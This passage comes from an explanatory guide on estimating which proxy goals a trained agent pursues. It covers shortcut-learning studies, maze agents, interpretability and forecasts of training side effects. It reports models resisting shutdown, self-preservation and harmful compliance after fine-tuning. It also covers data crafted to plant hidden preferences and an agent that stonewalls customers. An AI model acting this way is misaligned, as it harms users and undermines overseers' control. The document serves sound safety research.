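The experiments that linked extractability to behaviour began with a puzzle about BERT, an early language model. After training to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT accepted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer" because both sentences use the same words. Relying on word overlap gave the right answer for only 90% of the training examples with such overlap. A probe could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy, so the activations contained the information needed for a better rule.

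Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, built 20 small grammar tasks to find out when this happens. In each, a target feature (such as a verb agreeing with its subject) determined the correct answer, and a spurious feature (such as sentence length) accompanied it. They added counterexamples in which the spurious feature occurred alone, making up 0 to 50% of the training data, and recorded the lowest percentage at which the model became almost perfect.

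Models needed fewer counterexamples when the target feature was easy to extract relative to the other feature. The rank correlation between this relative ease and the rate of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was the easier feature to extract, models tended to learn it even if the two features coincided in every training example. In most cases, the ratio of the two features' extractability predicted the result better than the extractability of either feature alone.

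BERT and T5 could also learn all 20 targets with over 99% accuracy when Lovering and colleagues tested each target in isolation. So a model that could detect the right feature did not necessarily use it. The results are correlational, since nobody altered a feature's extractability to see whether models' use of it would change.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, asked whether the pattern also holds when a model learns from rewards. They rewarded GPT-2 for writing a positive continuation of a film review when the prompt contained a target feature, and a negative continuation when it did not. In the three tasks below, the spurious feature was easier to extract.

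| Target feature | Spurious feature | Bits for spurious / target | Ratio | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "film" instead of "movie" | the prompt opens with "A" | 113 / 174 | 0.65 | 1% |
| a rating of at least 6 out of 10 | the word "review" after the rating | 117 / 207 | 0.57 | 5% |
| an even number of spaces near the start | the prompt opens with a dash | 171 / 907 | 0.19 | 50% |

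The last column shows the share of training prompts that had to contain the spurious feature alone before the model earned high reward on new prompts of that kind. For the easiest targets, the model needed no such prompts in training.

The trend is clear, but the individual figures are less certain. The first two ratios each have an uncertainty of about 0.05, so their order could be wrong. The 50% figure is more doubtful. At that rate, GPT-2's reward fell sharply on prompts that contained both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest it had learned to write negative reviews whatever the prompt, which would earn high reward on the counterexamples without recognising the target. They also discarded runs in which training failed and studied one pair of features at a time. A larger version of GPT-2 and a second task, about toxic text, showed the same trend.

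BERT and GPT-2 are tiny by 2026 standards, and both studies are best read as early work. Later studies support the link between how easily a network can extract a feature and whether it uses that feature, but they show that reliability, competing features and earlier training can each make a forecast based on the ratio wrong.

### When ease beats reliability

In real data, the feature that is easiest to detect is often also the most reliable, so it is hard to tell which property the network responded to. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* by generating artificial data from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut, and controlling how reliable and how easy to detect each one was.

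*Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the correct answer, measured here as the share of cases in which the sign of the number matches the correct class. *Availability* is how easily the network can pick the feature out of its input. Multiplying a feature's signal raised its availability, and passing the signal through random nonlinear layers, which a network would have to undo, lowered it. The network received only the sum of the two signals, spread over 100 input values.

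A shortcut feature that is right 85% of the time carries information, so relying on it is not always a mistake. Hermann and colleagues therefore computed how much the best possible classifier would rely on the shortcut, and counted only reliance beyond that level as bias. When both features were 90% predictive, networks preferred the more available one. They also preferred a less predictive shortcut if it was sufficiently more available than the core feature. A shortcut that was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the core feature's signal produced a bias, which was larger in deeper networks.

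The same thing happened with images in which the colours of a circle and a square each partly predicted the answer. ResNet-18, a standard image network, was biased towards the shape that covered more pixels, even when that shape's colour was the less reliable predictor. This may also explain why ordinary training became much less robust in the Cheese on a Dish maze when more input grids marked the dish. Copying a feature is one way to multiply its signal, so the extra grids would have made the dish more available without making it a better predictor of where the cheese was.

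For agents that take images as input, you can make a first estimate of a feature's availability without a probe. Large, bright or repeated features are likely to be more available than small ones, and features the network can read directly from the input are more available than ones it has to calculate.

### Linear networks and the question of scatter

The network's design also affects the bias. Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs, were relatively unbiased. Adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to introduce the bias. Their mathematical analysis gave the same result, but they assumed that the examples within each class lie very close together.

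Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dropped that assumption and found that linear networks can depend on shortcuts too. Both analyses use the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. The kernel splits into patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue λ. In very wide networks, the error along a pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where t is training time and η is the learning rate, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. Lim and colleagues show that if most examples share a shortcut, the shortcut corresponds to a large eigenvalue.

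Learning a shortcut first would matter little if the network later caught up on everything else. The scatter in the data prevents this. Suppose the examples fall into clusters that lie in directions at right angles to each other. After training, the weight that a linear network gives to one cluster's direction has the size

π m / (V + π m²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m its distance from the origin and V the average variance within clusters. Take a shortcut cluster with 45% of the data and a cluster of exceptions with 5%, both at distance 1 (invented figures). With no scatter, both weights are 1. With V = 0.5, they are 0.47 and 0.09, and the shortcut counts about five times as much.

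The two papers conflict less than they first seem to. Lim and colleagues describe the best function that a linear network can learn from such data, and Hermann and colleagues would subtract much of that function's reliance on the feature before calling the rest a bias. Total reliance is the relevant quantity for ranking candidates, because an agent that relies on a proxy for good statistical reasons will still follow it when the situation changes.

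### When several shortcuts compete

Lim and colleagues also turned the theory into a measure of availability for real images, which scores a way of labelling the images by how closely it matches the patterns the network learns fastest. They tried it on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land. The labelling the network had learned scored higher than the correct one. However, they had identified that labelling by inspecting the network's predictions, so they did not predict it in advance.

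The measure failed in a version with smaller birds and an untrained network. Most of the pictures showed landbirds, and the network at first classified every bird as a landbird. The correct labels looked more available than the background because they agreed more often with these early predictions. After training, however, the network's predictions were closer to the background than to the correct labels. Lim and colleagues suspect that the network relied on the background because it was the better predictor, matching the correct label 95% of the time.

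This limit affects most rankings, because they usually involve many candidates. A low availability score may mean only that the network learns something else first. The studies by Lovering and colleagues and by Cruz and colleagues do not address this, since they never let more than one spurious feature compete with the target. It is sensible to compare the strongest candidates with each other as well as with the goal, and to be less confident if two or more are easy to detect.

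### What earlier training leaves behind

Availability also depends on what the network learned before. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats on pictures in which 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs were dark. When the network started from random weights, colour was more available than species, and the network relied on colour. The reverse was true of a copy already trained on ImageNet, a large collection that includes many labelled dogs and cats. Both networks were then trained on the same dog and cat pictures, so an estimate based only on those pictures would have been the same for both.

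Brown and Young's maze experiments show how this affects what agents pursue. Each agent learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, in 8-by-8 mazes that it saw as images. Many then had a second stage of training with a different object. Besides the 108 agents described earlier, Brown and Young trained 190 whose mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward. They tested all 298 agents on the same 276 pairings of objects.

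Agents often kept their preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though the final reward gave it no reason to prefer either.

Earlier training could also block later learning. When both goals were red, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for red. The agent could already reach the new goal by going for red, so it learned to value that goal's shape much less than it would have without the first stage. An agent that already has a proxy goal may therefore learn little about the rest of the intended goal.

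Whether agents favoured shape over colour depended on the particular shape and colour. The cross was the strongest feature, and black, also the wall colour, was the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds.

### Predicting preferences from a training history

Brown and Young built a model that predicts these preferences using only a description of the training. It represents each agent of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, and simulates how those numbers change as the agent learns to reach each goal in turn. Each stage starts with the numbers from the end of the previous one. The model uses the same 57 constants, fitted to the results, for all the agents.

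The core of the model is a table of similarities between features. If training on goal A starts from an agent that values nothing and runs to completion, the value that the agent then gives to object B is

value of B = (1 / τ) × sim(B, A) / sim(A, A).

The similarity sim(B, A) is the sum of the four table entries that pair each feature of B with each feature of A. The constant τ, which Brown and Young fitted as 0.698, limits how strongly the agent comes to value its goal.

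Suppose the goal is a red cross. In the fitted table, the entry for cross with cross is 8.88, red with red is 4.52, and red with cross is −0.41. The similarity of a red cross to itself is 8.88 + 4.52 − 0.41 − 0.41, or about 12.57. The similarity of a blue cross to the goal is the sum of 8.88 (cross with cross), −0.48 (blue with red), −0.13 (blue with cross) and −0.41 (cross with red), or about 7.87. The other rows are calculated the same way.

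| Object | Similarity to a red cross | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| red cross | 12.57 | 1.43 |
| blue cross | 7.87 | 0.90 |
| red diamond | 3.66 | 0.42 |
| blue diamond | −1.04 | −0.12 |

The model converts a difference in value, d, into a probability of choice with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Between a blue cross and a red diamond, d is 0.48, so when the first object the agent reaches is one of these two, it should be the blue cross about 62% of the time. Based on the table, "go to crosses" would therefore rank slightly above "go to red things" as a candidate for this agent.

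The full model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of the pairings with a clear preference, or 79.0% excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Brown and Young calculated both figures on the data they had used to fit the constants, but the model did almost as well on training histories left out of the fit. On the first measure, a version that used only the last training stage scored 77.3%, and one that used the stages but not their order scored 87.1%. In these mazes, an unordered list of what earlier training had rewarded contained most of the useful information about the agent's history.

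All of this comes from one network design and one training algorithm in one kind of maze. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, so their results cannot show how much the outcome would vary across random seeds.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* partly fills that gap with results from over 1,000 agents. It revisits an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line. This choice looks like a preference for colour, the opposite of the usual result in Brown and Young's mazes.

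This is partly because the agent could not always see the line. The game shrinks each image before passing it to the network, and in a sample of levels this made the line invisible about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who ran the study, built a simpler maze without this problem. Most of their first 100 agents, which differed only in random seed, still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green instead, many of the agents chose it.

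The reason appears to be that the network receives the image as separate grids for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either grid. One that uses the green grid will respond to a green line, and one that uses the red grid may ignore it. On a plain black background, agents trained on the yellow line split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one.

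"It prefers colour" was therefore a poor description of the candidate goal, and "it goes to whatever is bright in the green grid" would have been better for some agents. Brown and Young's red, green and blue objects each used only one grid, which avoided this ambiguity and may be one reason for the different result. This explanation is incomplete, because agents trained on a red line, also visible in only one grid, should have had no such ambiguity, yet they split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem.

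Of 512 agents that differed only in random seed, only one both strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was fully competent at reaching its target. A test of ten or twenty agents would almost certainly have missed it. Testing similar agents estimates how often an outcome occurs across training runs, but the agent being studied may be an exception.

### Does this still apply to large language models?

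A large language model can probably represent almost any feature that someone would list as a suspected proxy goal, so checking whether it can detect a feature rules out few candidates. The only useful evidence left is how easily the model represents each feature compared with the others, and its training history.

Investigators can usually skip the question of whether a language model can detect a feature, provided the model has enough information about its situation. BERT could already learn all 20 of Lovering and colleagues' targets, and a successful probe is weak evidence anyway. The question still matters for small networks trained from scratch, and for features that depend on facts missing from the input.

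Recent evidence suggests that relative ease still makes a difference. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests methods for getting accurate labels out of a language model without human-checked answers. The researchers added irrelevant features to a set of school mathematics problems and measured the effect on each method's accuracy. For most methods, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points when the added feature was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Punctuation changed accuracy by at most 5 points, and grammatical tense by at most 2.

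The model can surely detect all three features, so detection alone does not explain the gap. The researchers hypothesise that sycophancy is more salient to the model. But this explanation is circular if they judge salience only by how much a feature misleads. Measuring description length beforehand would be a better test. The experiment also concerns labelling, and an agent's goals might follow a different pattern.

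*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) uses the same two ideas to explain why a model may learn a fact in one language and fail to recall it in another. According to the paper, if the language of a text helps to predict the answer and is easy to recognise, the model learns that feature early. The feature then dominates the model's internal representation and keeps the languages separate. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' view that reliability and ease act together.

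Training can change which features a model learns easily. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that further training, by imitation or by reward, shifted which kinds of mathematical function a model tended to infer from a few data points. A description length measured before post-training may therefore be out of date for the finished agent. It is safer to measure it on the model as it was just before the training stage in which the candidate and the goal coincided.

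Training history is harder to establish for a language model than for a maze agent. Brown and Young could describe each history in one line, but pretraining covers an enormous range of text, and nobody has a list of what it taught the model to value. Investigators can check post-training records for rewards or examples that favoured the candidate, but finding none does not show that the model was neutral before post-training.

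### Turning the findings into a rough probability

No experiment shows how to convert a description length and a training history into the probability that an agent pursues a candidate. The following rule is a proposal, and its scale comes from Brown and Young's results.

1. Guess how many candidates on the list the agent really pursues. If the guess is 3 out of 30, each starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. This is for candidates whose pursuit would have cost too little reward in training to matter. Others should start lower.
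2. Divide the candidate's description length by the goal's. Double the odds if the result is below about 0.7, and halve them if it is above about 1.4. If the network cannot detect the goal at all, double the odds for every candidate that it can detect.
3. Double the odds again if earlier training rewarded the candidate or gave many examples of it. Halve them if earlier training taught the network to recognise or pursue the intended goal where the candidate was absent.
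4. For the range, divide and multiply the odds by 3. Use 5 instead if the measurements come from a different model or if several easily detected candidates compete.

The factor of 2 comes from the accuracy of Brown and Young's model, which used both the ease of features and the training history. The model was right 79% to 88% of the time, or at odds of between roughly 4 to 1 and 7 to 1. If ease and history contribute equally, each multiplies the odds by between 2 and 2.7, and 2 is the safer choice outside a controlled maze. The cutoffs of 0.7 and 1.4 are neater than the evidence supports, and the factors of 3 and 5 in the last step are based only on judgement.

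Applied to the complaints agent, with invented measurements and a list of 30 candidates, the rule gives these results.

| Candidate | Ease | Earlier training | Odds | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| end with a polite closing phrase | easier than the goal | many examples | 4 to 9 | 31% | 13–57% |
| get the customer to stop writing | easier than the goal | nothing known | 2 to 9 | 18% | 7–40% |
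| keep the customer's yearly spending up | harder than the goal | nothing known | 1 to 18 | 5% | 2–14% |

The probabilities can add up to more than 100%, because an agent can pursue several features at once, as Brown and Young's agents did with colours and shapes. Over the whole list they should add up to about 3, the number guessed at the start. If they add up to 8, either the guess was too low or too many candidates received a doubling, and the investigators should revise the guess or the doublings. The ranges for the closing phrase and the customer's silence overlap so much that these estimates alone are a poor reason to test the closing phrase first.

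## Getting cheap evidence from the trained agent and from similar models

Estimates of what a network pursues have wide ranges when they are based only on its design and training history, as the overlapping figures for the complaints agent showed. Investigators can often narrow these ranges before they build a new environment. The agent's logs may contain situations in which a candidate and the intended goal happened to favor different actions. Investigators may also be able to look inside the trained network or see what similar training did to other models. These sources, along with measurements of extractability, provide *screening evidence*, meaning evidence about a candidate that investigators gather with little effort before any decorrelation test.

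### A maze agent that sometimes prefers the corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of existing runs. It examines one of the maze agents trained by Langosco and colleagues. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so "go to the top-right corner" was an obvious candidate proxy goal. When the cheese can be anywhere, this agent sometimes fetches it and sometimes walks past it towards the corner. Mini and colleagues asked whether the layout of the maze predicts which it will do.

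The researchers ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes. They kept only mazes with a fork, a square where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate, and dropped those with the cheese inside the corner block. That left 5,239 runs in which the agent had a real choice. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so a measure is useful only if it predicts the outcome more accurately than always guessing "cheese" would.

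Mini and colleagues tried 11 measures. Ten were distances between two landmarks (the cheese, the fork, the corner square and the corner block), with each pair measured both in walking steps and in a straight line. The eleventh was the cheese's distance from the bottom-left of the grid. For each measure, they fitted a logistic regression to predict the probability that the agent reaches the cheese, and tested it on mazes left out of the fit. Six measures beat the baseline. As expected, a greater distance on any one of these six, taken alone, made the agent less likely to reach the cheese.

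| Distance | Measured in | Accuracy on its own | Direction of effect with all six together |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheese to corner block | straight line | 77.5% | reversed |
| cheese to corner square | straight line | 77.3% | unchanged |
| cheese to fork | straight line | 76.1% | unchanged |
| cheese to fork | steps | 75.4% | unchanged |
| cheese to corner block | steps | 73.5% | close to zero |
| cheese to corner square | steps | 73.2% | reversed |

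A regression on all six reached 84.1%, but its coefficients made little sense. Taken at face value, they implied that the agent was more likely to fetch the cheese when the walk from the cheese to the corner was longer.

Reversals like this are common when measures overlap. Statisticians gauge the overlap with the variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of one measure's variation that the other measures account for. Values above 4 are a warning. The factor was about 108 for the two straight-line distances between the cheese and the corner, so the other measures accounted for about 99% of the variation in each. With that much overlap, the regression could give one measure too much weight and offset it with a weight of the opposite sign on another. The two distances from the fork to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, so even in a regression with only those two, the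 factor would be 1 / (1 − 0.886²), or about 4.65.

To find out which effects were real, Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 2,000 random divisions of the data. Only three measures had effects that never changed sign: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner square, and the walking and straight-line distances from the fork to the cheese. A regression on these three alone was still 82.4% accurate. Removing the distance to the corner lowered accuracy to 75.9%. Removing the walking distance to the cheese lowered it only to 81.9%, and removing the straight-line distance to the cheese only to 81.7%, as expected, because these two distances provide mostly the same information.

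The researchers also edited mazes by hand. When they lengthened the walk from the fork to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the agent became far less likely to go for the cheese. This is better evidence than a regression because only the length of the walk changed.

The straight-line distance to the cheese has weaker support. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving it out did not reduce accuracy. Mini and colleagues also fitted the three measures to 13 of the agents from the same experiment, which differed in the size of the region where the cheese appeared in training. The effects of the other two measures had the expected sign in all 13 agents. The effect of straight-line distance had the expected sign in nine, was zero in three and was reversed in one, though each fit used only about 550 mazes.

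### Goals that depend on the situation

The runs suggest that it would be too simple to list "go to the corner" as a candidate goal for this agent and test whether it is true. The agent went for the cheese when the cheese was near the agent or the corner, and otherwise tended to head for the corner. In some mazes it reached neither. Mini and colleagues conclude that it pursues several goals and that the context determines which. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, also found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of goals. They suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues, but they often could not explain why it pursued one rather than another.

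A simpler explanation for part of this might be that the agent always values both the cheese and the corner but prefers sooner rewards, and so skips distant cheese. Such an agent should care only about walking distance, so an effect of straight-line distance would be evidence against this explanation, but that effect failed to replicate. The dispute matters little for choosing tests, since the agent's behaviour changes with the layout under either explanation.

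The description of a candidate should include the conditions under which it applies. "Goes to the corner if the cheese is far from both the corner and the agent" leads to a different test from "goes to the corner". If investigators put the cheese just outside the corner block, the agent would mostly fetch it, and they might wrongly conclude that the candidate was harmless.

Conditions also limit what investigators can learn from ordinary logs. Mini and colleagues could place the cheese anywhere in their simulator, so they could easily collect thousands of forks, and their study was practically a decorrelation test. The developers of the complaints agent would have to search past conversations for cases in which the quickest way to silence a customer didn't solve the problem. Suppose they find 40, and the agent chose silence in 30 of them (invented figures). The 95% interval for its rate of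 choosing silence is roughly 60% to 86%, which is enough to move the candidate up the list. But 40 cases are too few to separate the effects of overlapping conditions, such as the length of the conversation and the customer's anger.

If the agent had served the customer in all 40 cases, that would be reassuring only about similar conversations. Logs mostly contain situations that resemble training, where the agent is most likely to behave well. The developers would also have to check that the agent could have solved the problem in the 30 bad cases, since evasive answers could come from incompetence.

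### Looking inside the network

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which probably could not detect the coin, the maze agent could detect the cheese. Mini and colleagues found that the activity of 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through its network marked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity of these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising a single activation in one of these channels often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze.

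So the agent used the cheese's position but still often went to the corner. The search for channels must have missed other parts of the network that responded to the cheese, because moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels did. Investigators who don't find a feature inside a network may have looked in the wrong place.

These edits show what a part of the network does, but a ranking requires only a prediction of what the agent will do in new situations. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's internal activity on familiar inputs can supply that prediction. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to sort strings of parentheses into valid and invalid. In training, all valid strings were properly nested and all invalid strings had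 unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could reach perfect accuracy either by checking the nesting or by counting. The two rules give different answers for strings like "())(", which have equal numbers in the wrong order, and the models saw none of these in training.

Li and colleagues then looked at attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier symbol as it forms its answer. On the familiar strings, part of the attention in some models consistently separated the positions where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones from the other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with this pattern mostly applied the nesting rule to the new strings. But only 68% of the models that applied the nesting rule had the pattern.

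Finding a pattern can be strong evidence even when its absence would be only weak evidence. Assuming for the sake of the arithmetic that half of the models had followed the nesting rule, finding the pattern would have multiplied the odds of nesting by 24, while failing to find it would only have divided them by 3.

The pattern could predict a behaviour without causing it. Li and colleagues removed the pattern by forcing the models to spread their attention evenly. Some models then applied the nesting rule less often, as expected. But models with one version of the pattern applied the rule more often, so the pattern had been reducing their use of the rule it predicted. The pattern may be a by-product of learning the rule. In a second experiment, 79 language models learned to turn statements into questions, and another attention pattern again predicted which grammatical rule a model would apply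 to new sentences. Removing that pattern barely changed the models' behaviour. An investigator who discards every internal sign that fails a causal test would therefore discard some useful predictors.

This kind of prediction requires other models for comparison, and if those are similar enough, examining the network's internals may be unnecessary. Li and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen model that follows the nesting rule gets a higher score than one that does not, so chance is 50%. When some models with the same training settings were already available, predictions from the attention pattern were 85% accurate, while predictions from the settings alone (mainly the number of layers and the penalty on large weights) were 95% accurate. For models with new settings, accuracy fell to 73% using the attention pattern and 54% using the settings alone. Examining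 the network is therefore most useful when nobody has tested agents trained in the same way.

Of their 30 one-layer models trained without the penalty on large weights, 18 judged the new strings only by whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. None of them did this on familiar strings, where it would have given many wrong answers. Li and colleagues suspect that the models relied on this rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on the kind of strings they were trained on. A crude rule that the trained agent no longer seems to use can therefore still be a candidate.

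### What the same training did to other models

When developers have already trained similar models, the easiest forecast is that the new one will turn out the same way. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) compared this forecast with several others in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They pushed a language model towards one of 24 traits, such as cooperation, power-seeking and flattery, and measured how far each of the others moved, which they call spillover. They did this with three models and up to four methods: an instruction in the system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning (using the GRPO algorithm) that rewarded the trait directly.

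Some of the spillover was alarming. Fine-tuning a model to be cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, and fine-tuning it to claim sentience made it more inclined to preserve itself. Someone relying on human psychology would have predicted the opposite effect for cooperativeness.

The table shows how well each forecast matched the spillover from fine-tuning. The last column uses the rank correlation to estimate the share of randomly chosen pairs of shifts that the forecast would order correctly. This estimate assumes that forecasts and shifts follow a joint normal distribution.

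| Forecast based on | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| the same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 | 76% |
| a system prompt that asks for the trait | 0.58 | 70% |
| the average shift after training on other traits | 0.58 | 70% |
| predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 | 62% |
| predictions by the model about itself | 0.24 | 58% |

Forecasting with the system prompt requires no training, but a forecast that ignored the target trait did just as well. That forecast assumed only that each trait would move as far as it had moved on average after training on other traits. In one of the models, this general drift was back towards the model's state before post-training. Shared drift probably also explains some of the agreement between models, so a correlation of 0.71 does not mean that we can learn that much from other models about the effect of a particular goal.

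The correlations are lower for goals learned by reinforcement learning. The shifts GRPO caused in other models predicted the shifts it caused in a given model with a correlation of 0.63, while system prompts predicted them with a correlation of 0.52. Shifts from fine-tuning and GRPO had a correlation of only 0.42. So evidence from a model trained with the same method is more informative than evidence from a fine-tuned imitation, even if both were trained toward the same trait.

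These figures don't measure how well one can predict a proxy goal. The GRPO runs lasted at most 15 steps, and the models wrote single short replies instead of acting in an environment. The runs rewarded the trait itself, not something that the trait merely accompanied. Hunter and colleagues also ran each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the outcome varies by chance. Among the models that Li and colleagues trained, changing only the random seed could shift how often a model followed the nesting rule by more than 90 percentage points. Good results from two or three similar agents are therefore only mildly reassuring.

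### Forecasts from the training data

For agents built on language models, researchers have also tried to predict side effects from the training data before training, for example with persona vectors, a technique from 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as a tendency to flatter. Adding the vector to that activity makes the model show more of the trait, and investigators can check how far a set of training examples pushes the model in that direction. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors taken from early in the pretraining of OLMo 3, an open model, still steered the finished assistant. Investigators might therefore be able to reuse a vector from an earlier version of a model. But steering a model toward a trait with a vector does not show that the model tends toward that trait without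 it.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, forecast the effects of training without using named traits. They average the internal activity that a set of training examples produces in the untrained model, add this average to the model's activity while it answers test questions, and treat the change in its answers as the forecast. On one model, this took about a fifth of the computing time of real training. They tested the method on data that looked harmless but had been shaped, using other researchers' methods, to instil a hidden preference. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B, an open model, named each item as its favourite.

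| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| the United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast for Reagan was far too low, and the one for New York was in the wrong direction. But a ranking needs only the right order, and sorting the items by forecast rise gives Reagan, pandas, United Kingdom, New York, which is also their order by actual change. This is weak evidence, because there are just four cases and the forecast rises for Reagan and pandas differ by only 0.2 points. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of strengths for the added activity and reported the best result as their prediction. Someone who had to choose the strength in advance would probably do worse.

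*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, with more than 5,000 questions of the form "would fine-tuning this model on this data clearly increase this failure?", covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures such as flattery and deception. When asked directly, leading language models ranked a case where the failure appeared above one where it did not 48% to 65% of the time, so some did no better than chance. Chen and colleagues then built a forecaster in which a language model searches the data for corrupting patterns and a simple statistical model combines its ratings with past failure rates. The forecaster ranked these pairs correctly 80% of the time, on new data and on stronger models than any it had learned from.

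That figure probably overstates how much the method would help rank candidates. Most of the forecaster's information came from a rating of how broadly a dataset pushes a model towards misbehaviour, and that rating is the same for every failure on the dataset. The forecaster is therefore good at recognising bad datasets, but an investigator with one agent has one training history and wants to know which of 30 candidates it produced. Chen and colleagues also measured failures with multiple-choice questions, and when they used the ratings to clean real training data, the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

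Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, looked for cases that forecasters miss. They used automated search to produce 6,575 small datasets that look mostly ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unrelated ways, for example by making it resist shutdown. They then showed a sample of the datasets to 21 machine learning researchers and asked them to pick, from a list of eight behaviours, one that each dataset would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, which was that high because many datasets caused several of the behaviours.

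GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, scored 86%, but the baseline was high. About 67% of the datasets in the sample made models resist shutdown, so always giving that answer would have beaten the researchers. When only the behaviour the search had targeted counted as correct, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 57% of the time and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for chance.

Ye and colleagues also trained five other models on each dataset. When the language models used as judges had predicted a side effect, it appeared in all five models in 84% of cases. When none of the judges had predicted it, it appeared in all five in 53% of cases. Other models are therefore a poorer guide to unexpected side effects. Part of the gap may come from the search, which tried its datasets on one small model and could have picked up quirks of that model. Some side effects disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained the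 same model on the same data again.

### How far to move a candidate

No study has measured how much screening evidence should change the odds that an agent pursues a candidate. The limits below on that change are a proposal that extends the rule for odds in the previous section. Where a study reports how often a forecast gets the order right, the limit is roughly the ratio of right to wrong forecasts, so 72% accuracy gives a limit of about 2.5. The limits for logs and the reduced limit for forecasts from training data are based on judgement.

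| Evidence | Multiply the odds by at most | Divide the odds by at most | Why a reassuring result does not clear the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| logs in which candidate and goal part | 10 | 3 | the agent may behave differently in situations missing from the logs |
| an internal pattern that predicted behaviour in similar networks | 2.5 | 1.5 | a network can follow a rule without showing the pattern |
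| tests of agents with the same kind of training | 2.5 | 2.5 | agents can differ by chance alone |
| a system prompt that asks for the intended behaviour | 2 | 1.5 | training by reward changes a model differently |
| a forecast from the training data, or a language model's opinion | 1.5 | 1.5 | forecasters miss the surprising cases |

Logs get the highest limit because they show the agent itself choosing the candidate over the goal. If it does this repeatedly when it could have achieved the goal, investigators already know that it pursues the candidate in those situations. A test would then show how far the behaviour extends.

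The factors should not all be multiplied together, because the forecasts overlap. A system prompt, a similar agent and a language model's opinion may all reflect the same general tendency. It is safer to combine only the strongest forecast with the evidence from logs.

For the complaints agent, the odds were 4 to 9 for the polite closing phrase and 2 to 9 for the customer's silence. Suppose the developer had tested several earlier agents with the same kind of training, and most of them pursued silence but none pursued closing phrases (again invented). The odds for silence rise to 5 to 9, or 36%, and those for the closing phrase fall to 1.6 to 9, or 15%. With the same factor of 3 in each direction, the ranges are 16–63% for silence and 6–35% for the closing phrase. The ranges still overlap, but silence now ranks first.

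## Estimating the harm if the agent pursued the feature

The estimates so far are a 36% chance that the complaints agent pursues the customer's silence and a 15% chance that it pursues a polite closing phrase. Neither figure measures how much damage the agent would do. An agent that pursued closing phrases might irritate a few people, whereas one that pursued silence might stonewall customers the company owes money. Harm therefore needs a separate estimate, which assumes that the agent pursues the candidate and is good at it.

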